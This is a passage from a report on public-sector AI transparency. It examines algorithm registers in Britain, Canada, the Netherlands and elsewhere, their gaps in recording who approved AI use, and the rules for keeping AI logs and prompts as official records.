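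Camden marked the field on appeals "not applicable" because the software produces a list of tenants to contact and makes no decisions. But the project was partly meant to offer tenants support before their debts grew, and the council itself names the risk that the software may give urgent cases a low priority. A tenant whose urgent case was ranked low would miss a helpful call, have no decision to appeal against and probably never find out.

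A reader also cannot tell whether the delegation was in force when the record appeared. Camden completed its data protection assessment in March 2024 and published the record ten months later, but the record still described the staff training and the bias test as future steps. By then a six-month pilot might have ended or not yet begun.

Camden's data section covers the rent records it supplies but not the data on which Mobysoft trained its model. The newer, fourth version of the template would fix this gap, though suppliers can still decline to answer. It separates the two kinds of data and suits bought-in products better, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

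### Canada's first federal register

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first AI register, a data set officials had compiled from several existing sources. They called it a "minimum viable product", a software term for a first version just good enough to get feedback, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. Teresa Scassa explains in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the government did not intend this version to be final in form or content. The data set has 23 columns, including English and French versions of the same items, and covers details such as each system's users, developer, status, data sources and expected results.

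Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. These came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations, though some of the others may have had no AI to report. About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, 44 per cent were still in development and 39 per cent were in production.

To find out what the entries left out, the researchers used a framework called Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS) as their list of what a full description would contain. It covers the algorithm itself (including its data, the kind of support it gives and how uncertain its results are), the surrounding bureaucracy (its resources, training and laws) and human discretion (professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb). The first author coded the text of the entries under these headings, and all four authors settled doubtful cases in discussion. They also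 coded absences, so an entry that never mentioned error contributed to the findings.

Three things were usually missing or thin:

- Training rarely appeared, even for systems used in medical assessment or security screening, where staff have to interpret uncertain results.
- Some entries acknowledged uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others stressed its reliability or did not mention possible errors at all.
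- Many entries left final decisions to staff without explaining how staff used the system's output. The border agency's SSAName3, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. A reader cannot tell from its entry whether a flag is a hint to the officer or sets off a mandatory check.

The researchers conclude from this that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and not as "contestable decision-making". The entry for ProteBee, an analysis tool, gives its aim as cutting processing time by at least half. That would help a manager deciding whether to buy something similar, but a traveller stopped at the border needs to know things like what the software flagged and whether an officer could have ignored it.

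The register does not list Chinook by name, although the immigration department uses the tool in processing visa and permit applications and the public has been concerned about it for years. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who knows it only as Chinook would still not find it.

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They could see only what the register contained, not undocumented systems or staff's daily work, and they accept that another framework would bring out other features. They also did not measure how often independent coders would agree. That omission is common in interpretive research, but it makes the patterns harder to verify than the counts.

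Some details may also be missing simply because the form had no column for them. The columns that Scassa lists don't cover staff training or human oversight, so a department that trained its staff well had no obvious place to mention it. The omissions are therefore better evidence about the form than about the departments. This fits the researchers' argument that a register shapes what people can hold a government to account for, but it also means that better columns could fill some of the gaps. The British form has questions about training and human review, and Camden answered both, though only by describing plans. Scassa would add the point at which a person oversees the system, links to impact assessments, and evidence of performance. She expects that registers will also need a way to record AI agents.

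### The dispute over Amsterdam and Helsinki

Canada's register has revived an argument that began with the first city registers, which Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in September 2020. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them in an editorial. He thought they would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility, and that officials would use it better simply because "someone may be watching". He also expected the cities to add more services easily.

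Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that he was praising what the registers were meant to be. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers together held eight entries, mostly for chatbots in Helsinki, and the cities chose what to include. Neither register covered welfare or policing, although the Dutch government had fallen in 2021 after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Amsterdam's register described the city's own camera cars for parking control but not the commercial ones on the same streets. While Cath and Jansen were preparing their reply, Amsterdam removed two entries without a clear explanation, including one for a system that monitored social distancing during the pandemic.

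They warned of "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also objected that a city registers a system after deciding to use it, so the register, however good its entries, comes too late to help decide whether the city should use AI for that purpose at all.

Registers now include some of the most sensitive uses, which Cath and Jansen doubted would ever appear. Scassa notes that the Dutch national register has 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing. Several British police forces have also published records of risk-assessment tools. Even in 2021, one of Amsterdam's systems estimated how likely residents were to be illegally letting their homes to tourists, so the entries were less harmless than Cath and Jansen suggested by calling them "largely uncontentious".

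In 2024 Esther Nieuwenhuizen reported that Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups found the published information of limited use, and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. A detailed entry can still mislead. In 2022 two British police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published a record for a planned tool to grade the risk of domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the record. Readers could learn only from other sources that the tool was on hold.

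Nieuwenhuizen also found that registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, a review of research on European registers. This supports Floridi's hope that registers would improve officials' conduct, but not necessarily his explanation, because a demanding internal form might have the same effect even if the public never saw it.

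Outsiders do sometimes use the records, however. Amnesty International UK drew on British ones in a 2025 investigation of police algorithms. Pi and colleagues add that even entries with little detail are useful, because together they show which bodies use which kinds of tool.

Nobody has settled whether registers increase public trust. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated this in March 2026 by analysing published records, but its public progress report does not include the findings. Analysing records could show whether they are clear, but somebody would have to ask readers whether the records made them trust the government more.

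Registers seem to help accountability most by making officials answer awkward questions and by giving expert outsiders a place to start. They do much less for a person who wants to contest one decision. Cath and Jansen had already observed that holding governments to account falls to a few overburdened experts, campaign groups and journalists.

### Why entries describe a system and not a delegation

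Neither the British template nor Canada's first version has a field for the person who approved handing the work to AI. The proposed German register has 30 fields, including some about the person who submits the entry, but that may be an employee who had no part in the decision. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, by Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, reports that a network of campaign groups and academics reviewed 27 registers and similar initiatives and concluded that existing frameworks tend to neglect "who decided to use AI, on what legal basis".

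The main reason is that each entry is about a tool. A supplier or a data scientist can describe a tool at any time because they can still inspect it. A delegation happens on a particular day, when someone with authority agrees to it, and the evidence may be in committee minutes or an email in another department. The British guidance advises the person writing a record to consult the tool's users, developers and suppliers, but does not tell them to find the approval.

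The "senior responsible owner" is accountable for the tool now but may have inherited it from the person who decided to use it. If Camden appointed a new Head of Leaseholder Services and Housing Income, the new head would become the owner of a pilot that a predecessor might have approved, and the record would stay the same. Without a date, a job title does not show who held the post when the organisation made the decision.

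When a tool moves from pilot to full use, the organisation has decided to rely on it more, but the template records only the new phase. The guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months to keep them up to date. A team can do this for years and keep its record accurate even if nobody has reconsidered the system since it was introduced.

Four short fields would fix most of this: the approver's job title, the authority for the decision, its date, and the date or condition for reconsidering it. The invented housing office could write: "Head of housing, under the city's rules on spending powers, 2 March 2026; expires 28 February 2027." This would add a few minutes to the hours it already takes to complete a British record.

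An organisation may have several approvers, such as a purchasing board that agrees to the contract, a data protection officer who signs the assessment, and a manager who turns the software on. In that case the entry should give the decision that first let the software work on real cases, since that is when it could begin to affect people. If the organisation cannot identify that decision, it should say so in the field. A survey of 34 European registers, which *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* also covers, recommends that public bodies explain missing information instead of leaving fields empty. Camden Council did this for the model version by writing "Unknown (supplier did not share)", which is more useful than a blank because readers know whom to ask.

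## Keeping registers complete and current

Readers can see when a field in a register is blank, but they can't tell from the register alone that an organisation has left out a whole system. To judge whether the list is complete, outsiders need another source that shows how many entries there should be. Dutch auditors provided a rough one in 2024.

### The Dutch count of AI systems

For its 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 public bodies which AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All of them replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these (5 per cent) were in the national algorithm register.

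That percentage understates the register's coverage. The 433 systems include 141 that the bodies had already ended, 167 that were still experiments and 120 that were in use. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18 per cent of the reported AI in use. The court did not publish their status, so the true share may be lower. National policy was also to publish only the "impactful" systems in the register, by the end of 2025.

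*Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), by the open-government campaign group Open State, gave a worse figure, putting the share of impactful government algorithms in the register at 2 per cent after two years. The register held 675 entries at the start of 2025, so if all of them were impactful, the government would have had about 34,000 such algorithms. If only half were, the total would be about 17,000. The 2 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the total number of impactful algorithms, which nobody has counted.

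The court's total has weaknesses too. The bodies reported their own systems, and the court did not check whether their lists were correct or complete. It also left out software that follows only rules written by people, military systems, and AI that civil servants use on their own initiative.

The court also noticed that bodies have a reason to play down their systems' risks, because the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and none for minimal-risk ones. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the bodies rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and they did not know the rating of the other 42. Three bodies that used AI to compare fingerprints put it in three different categories. All three may have been right, because the Act rates the use and not the software, but a reader could not tell from the ratings.

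### Growth without a legal duty

The register has grown quickly since then. A minister counted 123 entries in the parliamentary year 2022–23, according to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The total rose from 675 in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, and the Algorithm Register listed 1,424 by spring 2026.

No law required this, and much of the pressure came from parliament. In a motion recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the MP Six Dijkstra noted that only a small part of the register had been filled, although the government hoped to fill it by the end of 2025. Ministries then had to send parliament their plans for registering impactful algorithms. They also agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a letter from the national government (Nederlandse overheid, 2025).

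Some ministries gave their agencies practical help. The justice ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it set up a project group in 2023, which helped agencies write their entries in simple Dutch and organised two rounds of publication a year. Such help probably matters most to small bodies. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, finds that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have few staff to spare for managing new technology.

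A register can also help the organisation that fills it in. The Dutch competition authority says the register helps it see more clearly which algorithms it uses and for what purpose, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). The source is a government website that promotes such work, but the claim is plausible because an authority has to find its algorithms before it can describe them.

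The growth had several possible causes, including the approach of the AI Act, and nobody has separated their effects. The totals are also a poor measure of completeness. In 2025 the finance ministry reported 48 entries for customs but only five for the service that pays childcare and other benefits (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Without knowing how many algorithms each service found when it searched, a reader can't tell whether customs automates far more or the benefits service is hiding something.

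The prime minister's ministry had only one entry, but its list may well be complete. It told the Tweede Kamer that it had finished an inventory of its algorithms in 2024, assessed the impact of each and found one impactful algorithm. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the economic affairs ministry listed zero entries for its IT service and its digital infrastructure inspectorate. It also explained there that organisations first had to take stock of all their algorithms, so a zero could mean that a body had nothing to register or that it had not finished looking.

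New entries may also describe less important systems. Of the ten most recently changed entries in spring 2026, only two were in the category "impactful algorithms". The rest were in "other algorithms" and included a payroll platform and a tool that warns staff when an email contains sensitive information. Ten entries are too few to judge the register by, and bodies may simply have registered their most important systems first, as the ministries had told them to. Still, a register can grow by hundreds of entries without covering many more of the decisions that affect people.

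The same product can also appear several times. If fifty municipalities each register the same supplier's permit software, the total rises by fifty. This is correct for a record of delegations, because each municipality made its own decision to rely on the software, but the total overstates how many different systems the government uses.

### Why the government declined to make a law

The Dutch government had planned to make the register compulsory, and listed this legal duty among its measures for protecting human rights in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer. In September 2025, it told parliament that such a duty was not appropriate for the time being.

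*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) gave the reasons. Public bodies had become more aware of the risks of algorithms, and the AI Act had made it clearer which uses were risky. Ongoing work on algorithmic decisions and automated selection would probably make registration more urgent for them anyway. Above all, the state secretary argued that full and correct registration depends crucially on solid supervision.

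He therefore wanted to turn the Algoritmekader, a government guide to the responsible use of algorithms, into an auditable standard. An independent IT auditor would judge whether an organisation met it. The organisation's leaders would then answer for the result to their elected council or other governing body, and national supervisors would build on that.

The argument about supervision is a good one. Even with a legal duty to register, somebody has to look for unregistered systems, and an official who doesn't recognise a spreadsheet as an algorithm won't register it. A legal duty also helps supervision, because an auditor who finds a missing entry can do more about it if the organisation was obliged to make one.

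The government's plan also needed staff to know the guide. The central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, studied its use at eight national bodies, including the tax office, and the results came out in October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the guide had been largely unknown at six of the eight before the study. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight bodies could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law. Eight bodies cannot represent the whole government, but a year after the state secretary's letter, these bodies were mostly not putting into practice the guide he had preferred to a law.

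The auditors suggested a decision tree that would show an organisation which requirements apply to the type and current stage of its algorithm. They also found that the guide concentrates on AI and covers other algorithms less thoroughly, such as those for automated risk selection. This gap is a problem because staff in the country already have trouble recognising risk selection.

### What the auditors found in the register

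The state secretary had also asked the audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries, and the auditors examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. Administrative fields were almost always filled in properly, but those requiring an explanation mostly departed from the official standard. Under "considerations", where a body should weigh a system's advantages against its drawbacks, almost all the entries gave only advantages. The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries at all.

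These results suggest that counting filled fields would overstate the quality of the register. A body can list three benefits and no drawbacks in the "considerations" field, and an automated check for blanks will accept the entry.

The audit also found a likely cause of missing entries. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. The blind spot is large, because 83 of the 287 systems in the Court of Audit's count (29 per cent) came from outside suppliers. One organisation told the Court of Audit that there was now a real chance of bringing in AI without knowing it. It was also not always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it, so each can assume that the other will. The auditors want the interior ministry to settle this with clear guidelines.

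To make registration somebody's job, one body assigns responsibilities for each algorithm separately instead of only for the organisation as a whole. This takes more work, but a particular person should then notice when an entry no longer matches the system.

### Estimating what a register lacks

The 37 entries could show how well bodies describe the systems they register, but not how many systems had no entry. To find those, an auditor has to start from another source, such as invoices or software licences, and check whether each system found there is in the register.

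Suppose the city with the invented housing office has 60 systems in its register. An auditor goes through the city's invoices and finds 40 systems that belong in the register, but only 24 of them are there. The register has caught 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all the city's systems, then:

estimated total = 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100

About 40 systems would be missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

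The estimate depends on the assumption that the register covers all kinds of system equally well. Software that staff built themselves has no invoice, so if staff register it more reliably than bought software, as the Dutch audit suggests they might, the true total is below 100. The estimate would still be much better than quoting the 60 entries alone, and the auditor would also have the names of 16 missing systems.

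The Australian information commissioner's review of 23 agencies' websites took a similar approach, starting from laws that permit automation rather than from what the agencies had chosen to publish. The reviewers could identify agencies worth questioning but not calculate how many systems were missing.

### British records and the budget

British departments have been under a mandate since 2024, imposed by government policy rather than law. Officials phased it in from March of that year and, as the Government Digital Service later explained, asked each organisation to map every tool the mandate covered. By May 2025 the public repository held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. It had 125 by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

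The voluntary Dutch register was more than ten times as large as the British one, but the two differ in scope. Dutch municipalities contribute many entries, and the register accepts minor tools, while the British mandate covers only central government and leaves out routine office tools. The difference in size therefore does not show that the voluntary approach works better.

In December 2025 British departments met a target to publish a record for every tool they had identified as within the mandate. The Government Digital Service announced that this gave it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. However, the target covered only tools identified by March 2025, so departments could meet it without recording a tool introduced that summer. It also excluded arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. One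 of them, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, has published a record for the tool it uses to decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit first, but departments could have met the target without that record.

When an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government, the minister Ian Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied that no single mandatory reporting system "centrally tallies every operational tool". The full picture announced in December therefore covered only the tools that departments had recognised, judged to be within the mandate and listed in time.

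Murray also said that the government enforces the mandate by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they receive money for a tool within its scope. This sounds stricter than the official 2025 guidance, which said that answering "no" to the question about transparency would not automatically lead to rejection. The two may be compatible if officials talk to a team that answers "no" until it agrees to publish.

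Control over money is attractive because it applies when the team needs something. But a commitment made before the work begins is not a published record, and Murray did not say who checks later whether the team has kept it. The control also doesn't cover tools that need no new money, such as an AI function added in an update to software the department already has.

In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering public bodies outside the December target support sessions on mapping their tools and writing records. The Service had taken over the standard at the start of that year, when it absorbed the two teams that had run it. This matters for keeping records current because someone has to keep asking departments about new tools after a deadline has passed.

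### Legal duties in Australia and the EU

Australia's new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies is legally binding and starts on 10 December 2026. It applies to federal agencies and many private companies, and it covers computer programs of any kind, including those that do only simple arithmetic.

It will not produce a register, though. Each organisation has to describe kinds of decisions, not individual systems, on its own website, so ten programs that help decide the same kind of application could appear as one line. To check compliance, the regulator has to read each organisation's policy and compare it with what the organisation does. The review of 23 agencies suggests that a duty to publish may not be enough. Freedom of information law already required federal agencies to publish material about how they make decisions, but most of those reviewed disclosed nothing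 clear about automation.

The EU AI Act instead creates a central database, which the European Commission runs under Article 71. Article 49 requires suppliers to register high-risk systems and public bodies to register their use of them. Entries about policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see.

As adopted in 2024, Article 49 also dealt with the incentive that the Dutch auditors had noticed. A supplier whose system belonged to one of the Act's high-risk areas still had to register it, even if the supplier considered it exempt. A company could avoid the other requirements by claiming the exemption, but it had to disclose the claim. This is a sensible design for any register, because the supplier only has to make one entry and the regulator gets a list of the systems most likely to be in the wrong category.

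The EU planned to start registration in 2026 but has postponed its rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III to December 2027. The EU requirement therefore cannot have forced the Dutch register to grow, though some bodies may have been preparing for it. Like the American inventory, the EU database leaves out software that follows only rules written by people.

### Which method would notice a change

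Each of these methods works at a different moment in the life of a system. The invented housing office shows what each would catch.

| Change at the housing office | Budget approval | Supplier's contract | Yearly survey of staff | Audit that starts from other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city buys the sorting agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the invoice |
| A free update adds the ordering agent | No | Only if the supplier must report new functions | If staff recognise it as a new system | Perhaps, from the orders it places |
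| A clerk writes a script that deletes duplicate requests | No | No | If the clerk thinks of it as an algorithm | Only if the auditor examines the office's files |
| The office stops using the sorting agent | No | When the contract ends | Yes | Yes, if payments or logs have stopped |

The clerk's script is the hardest to find because it costs nothing, no supplier knows about it, and the clerk may regard it as tidying up. It could still harm a tenant whose second message about a leak looks like a copy of the first. A legal duty would give the city a reason to search for such scripts, but to find them it would have to ask staff plain questions, such as whether any program changes or deletes a request before a person has read it.

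Unlike the methods in the table, publicity puts pressure on organisations without finding their systems. Dutch MPs got ministries to produce schedules by complaining about an incomplete register. They could do this because the ministries had promised a result by a certain date. But this pressure rewards visible progress, and the easiest way to show progress is to add entries for harmless tools. Parliament would learn more if each ministry reported how many algorithms it has found, how many of those belong in the register, and how many of those it has entered.

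Tying funding to the register seems the most promising method governments have tried for keeping it current, provided the check is repeated. Britain asks for a commitment when a team requests money for a tool, but most software contracts later come up for renewal, which allows another check. If the city's finance office refused to renew a contract until someone confirmed the system's entry, the housing office would have to look again at what its software does, and would probably discover the ordering agent.

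## Which logs and papers must be kept, and for how long

Even a complete and current register shows only which systems an organisation uses. To find out why a system put one tenant's request at the bottom of the queue in January, an investigator needs the tenant's message, the system's output, and the version and settings that produced it. An organisation may have all of these records without being required to keep them.

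A record, in the legal sense used here, is material that an organisation must keep for a certain time. Other material can disappear within weeks without anyone trying to hide it. An employee may switch off the chat history. A conversation stored only on the supplier's servers may be lost when the supplier clears old data or the contract ends. The supplier may replace the model behind its product, so that customers can no longer run the old one. A technician may overwrite an agent's written instructions with an improved version.

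### When a US agency has to keep a prompt

On 21 August 2026 the National Archives and Records Administration, which oversees record-keeping in the US federal government, sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Information becomes a record only if an agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to, as evidence of its activities or for the information it contains.

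Much of what employees type at work could meet the first condition, so the difficult question is usually whether the material is worth preserving. NARA tells agencies to consider whether staff used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it or built it into the agency's systems. They should also consider whether the agency controls it and whether they need it for legal or business reasons. Some of the examples are:

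| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The agency saves them in its own system, and staff share them or use them officially | An employee keeps them only as a reminder |
| Outputs | The agency saves them and uses them in its business | Research results that nobody uses |
| Meeting summaries | Staff circulate them, or they are the official account | Notes for one person's recollection |
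| Audit trails (logs of queries and results) | The agency captures one for an investigation | An employee keeps one for convenience |
| Software | The agency wrote it, paid for its creation or significantly modified it | Commercial products such as ChatGPT |

A log's status can change. If a security department suspects an employee of misusing the AI platform and copies that person's queries into an investigation file, the copy becomes a record. Until then, the log is not a record merely because the AI system retains it.

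Each agency decides which of its materials are records, although it can ask NARA about particular cases. This makes sense because the agency knows best what its staff relied on. But some of the tests depend on what the agency has already saved, so an agency that saves little may be required to keep little. The guidance partly prevents this, since material that no existing policy covers can still be a record if the agency needs it, and agencies' policies must protect the rights of people affected by their actions. However, the agency itself judges whether it needs to keep a prompt, even when it would rather not keep it.

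Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that NARA has approved, but some schedules allow very short retention periods. "Transitory" records are those an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy them once it no longer needs them. "Intermediary" records are those staff used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy them once the later record exists. For other material, the retention period usually depends on the type of record produced, so an email that AI drafted follows the rules for emails.

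A prompt that produced an official letter could therefore disappear on the day staff finished it, while the letter stayed on file for years. The judges in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, had much the same problem because they had the letter but no explanation of how a sentence about interest had got into it.

The US Army had chosen a broader rule a year earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) directs those who run its AI systems to keep all user interactions as official records, including prompts and AI-generated content. Employees then don't have to decide whether to keep each prompt, but the Army has to store and protect a lot of trivial material.

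### The housing office under the American tests

The Federal Records Act does not apply to the invented city housing office, but its tests give fairly clear answers for most of the office's papers.

| Material | A record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting agent's approval of a 450-euro repair | Yes | The office acts on it and spends money |
| Its recommendation on a dearer repair, which the clerk rejects | Probably | The clerk considered it when making a decision |
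| A clerk's question about how to word a reply, with an answer the clerk never used | No | Nobody acted on it |
| The office's own written instructions to the agent | Probably | The office wrote them, and they shape every decision |
| The supplier's model | No | It is a commercial product |
| The log of every step the agent took | Uncertain | It depends on whether the office uses the log |

The log matters most to the elderly tenant who wrote that her radiators were "a bit cold". The office relied on the agent's ranking, so the ranking is probably a record. But the steps that might explain it may exist only in the log, such as which other requests the agent compared with hers. If she complains within a week, the office will copy the log into her file. If she complains after four months and the office deletes logs after ninety days, it can confirm that her request was ranked near the bottom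 but can't explain why.

### What the EU AI Act requires systems to log

The EU AI Act takes a different approach, because it requires high-risk systems to have logging built in. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article mostly sets purposes for the logs and leaves the content open. The logs must capture events that help to:

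- identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or a substantial modification to it;
- support the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market;
- let the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor how it operates.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in camera footage. These logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

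Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

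Six months can be too short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a high-risk system wrongly gives a request low priority on 10 January 2028. If the organisation keeps logs for the minimum period, it may delete this entry on 10 July, and a person who first sees a lawyer in September will be too late to obtain it. The organisation would have trouble calling six months "appropriate" if people had three years to sue, but the Act does not set a longer period for such cases. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, according to a guide by the vendor Flux Point Studios, so an investigator could still learn how the system was designed after the logs had been deleted.

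Organisations can also easily lose control of their logs. The same guide warns that a system often outlives the software contract under which a supplier keeps its logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that mid-sized companies often lack proof that their retention policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

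None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them but left the wording of Article 12 unchanged. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

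The amendment may also reduce logging for some of those products. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit specific duties where the safety law for a product offers at least equal protection. The provision covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so deployers would still have to keep whatever logs the product makes.

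### Logs without the delegation

Article 12 is about how a system functions, so a log can comply with it without recording which official gave the system its task, why, or within what limits. Even a biometric log names only the people who checked a match, and they may have had no part in the decision to use the system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough to comply with the article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles and oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between parties, how the system's declared role compares with its observed one, and who was responsible for the final decision. Comparing the two roles would help identify a clerk who has stopped making decisions. The paper illustrates its proposal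 with an invented hiring process and one public case about an airline. The proposal is one interpretation of the law, and regulators may read the article more narrowly.

A log doesn't have to include the reasons for delegating a task to AI if each entry has the system's inventory ID, which an auditor can use to find the documents that explain them.

Technical standards should eventually make the logging duty more precise, but the two main ones were still drafts in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists it at that stage. It describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in the logs. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. It covers how to choose which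 events to log and what deployers need for monitoring, according to the German engineering association VDE. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

### A minister's ChatGPT history

People have already used freedom of information requests to test whether an official's exchanges with a chatbot are public records. In January 2025, *New Scientist* magazine asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle.

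On 11 February, DSIT refused a request for an export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. The history mixed private and official conversations, and the law covered only the official ones. Separating them in the exported data would have cost more than £600, the limit above which the department could refuse (DSIT, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The department suggested asking instead for a plain text copy of the prompts and answers from his work as minister. It received a request in those words the same day and met it on 11 March (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

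As UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what words such as "antimatter" meant (City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*). These questions suggest that he used the chatbot to get information, not to make decisions.

Three days after Kyle's AI exchanges were released, someone requested the official AI exchanges of four of his fellow ministers. DSIT (2025) refused because the search had found a large volume of material, and passages it might have to withhold were scattered throughout.

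The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has since confirmed in its general advice, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that the law covers prompts and outputs from staff's work if the authority holds them, and that the authority must search any AI tool that stores them. It advises moving official material into the authority's own record system, with set retention periods. If Kyle's office had done this from the start, it would have avoided most of the cost of separating his conversations.

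The law is less clear in the United States, where no court had published a decision on the question by September 2026. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) reports that the federal housing department withheld prompts behind its policies on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations, while the Texas transport department released many of its employees' conversations with AI.

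### Keeping more or keeping less

The best recent evidence for keeping more records comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the journalist Steven Hsieh sent over 120 local governments more than 150 requests for chatbot sessions they had used in drafting laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, released all 1,974 sessions from his account.

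In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The chatbot wrote and edited most of the ordinance that the council passed less than three months later. Before the vote, one member praised the work without knowing who had done it. The prompts show how much of the text the city delegated to a machine, which can't be seen from the finished ordinance. Under the federal tests, prompts left in a free personal account might never have become records, or might have been intermediary records that Spell could delete once the ordinance existed.

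Full logs also help people who contest a decision and organisations that want to learn from mistakes. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, published on a trade site for government contractors, recommends that agencies keep data on errors, overrides and complaints when a system affects rights or benefits. Forty overrides of the same kind of recommendation suggest a fault, even if any single override may mean little.

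There are serious objections to keeping logs, though. Tenants' messages mention illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Dutch agencies delete their risk selections partly so that an old suspicion cannot count against someone later. If a log records an agent's recommendations and the clerks' decisions, a manager could use it to rank the clerks by speed. Staff who dislike this may move their questions to private accounts, which would leave the organisation with a worse record than before. Logs can also collect door codes and bank details, and a single breach would expose them all.

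Keeping everything costs money, but the British case suggests that searching and sorting records can cost more than storing them. Protecting frank internal discussion is a better reason to restrict access to records than to delete them. If an agency keeps its prompts but refuses to publish them, a court can still examine the refusal and an auditor may still be able to read the prompts. Restricting access is a weaker alternative to deletion when the concern is privacy or security, because a thief can take any records that exist, however strict the access rules.

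Organisations can reduce the conflict by keeping different materials for different periods. The housing office might use these tiers, with invented periods:

| Material | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the agent's instructions and settings | The life of the system, plus the time people have to sue | Managers and auditors |
| One line per decision: request number, time, agent version, recommendation, clerk's decision | Until the tenant can no longer sue | Complaints staff and auditors |
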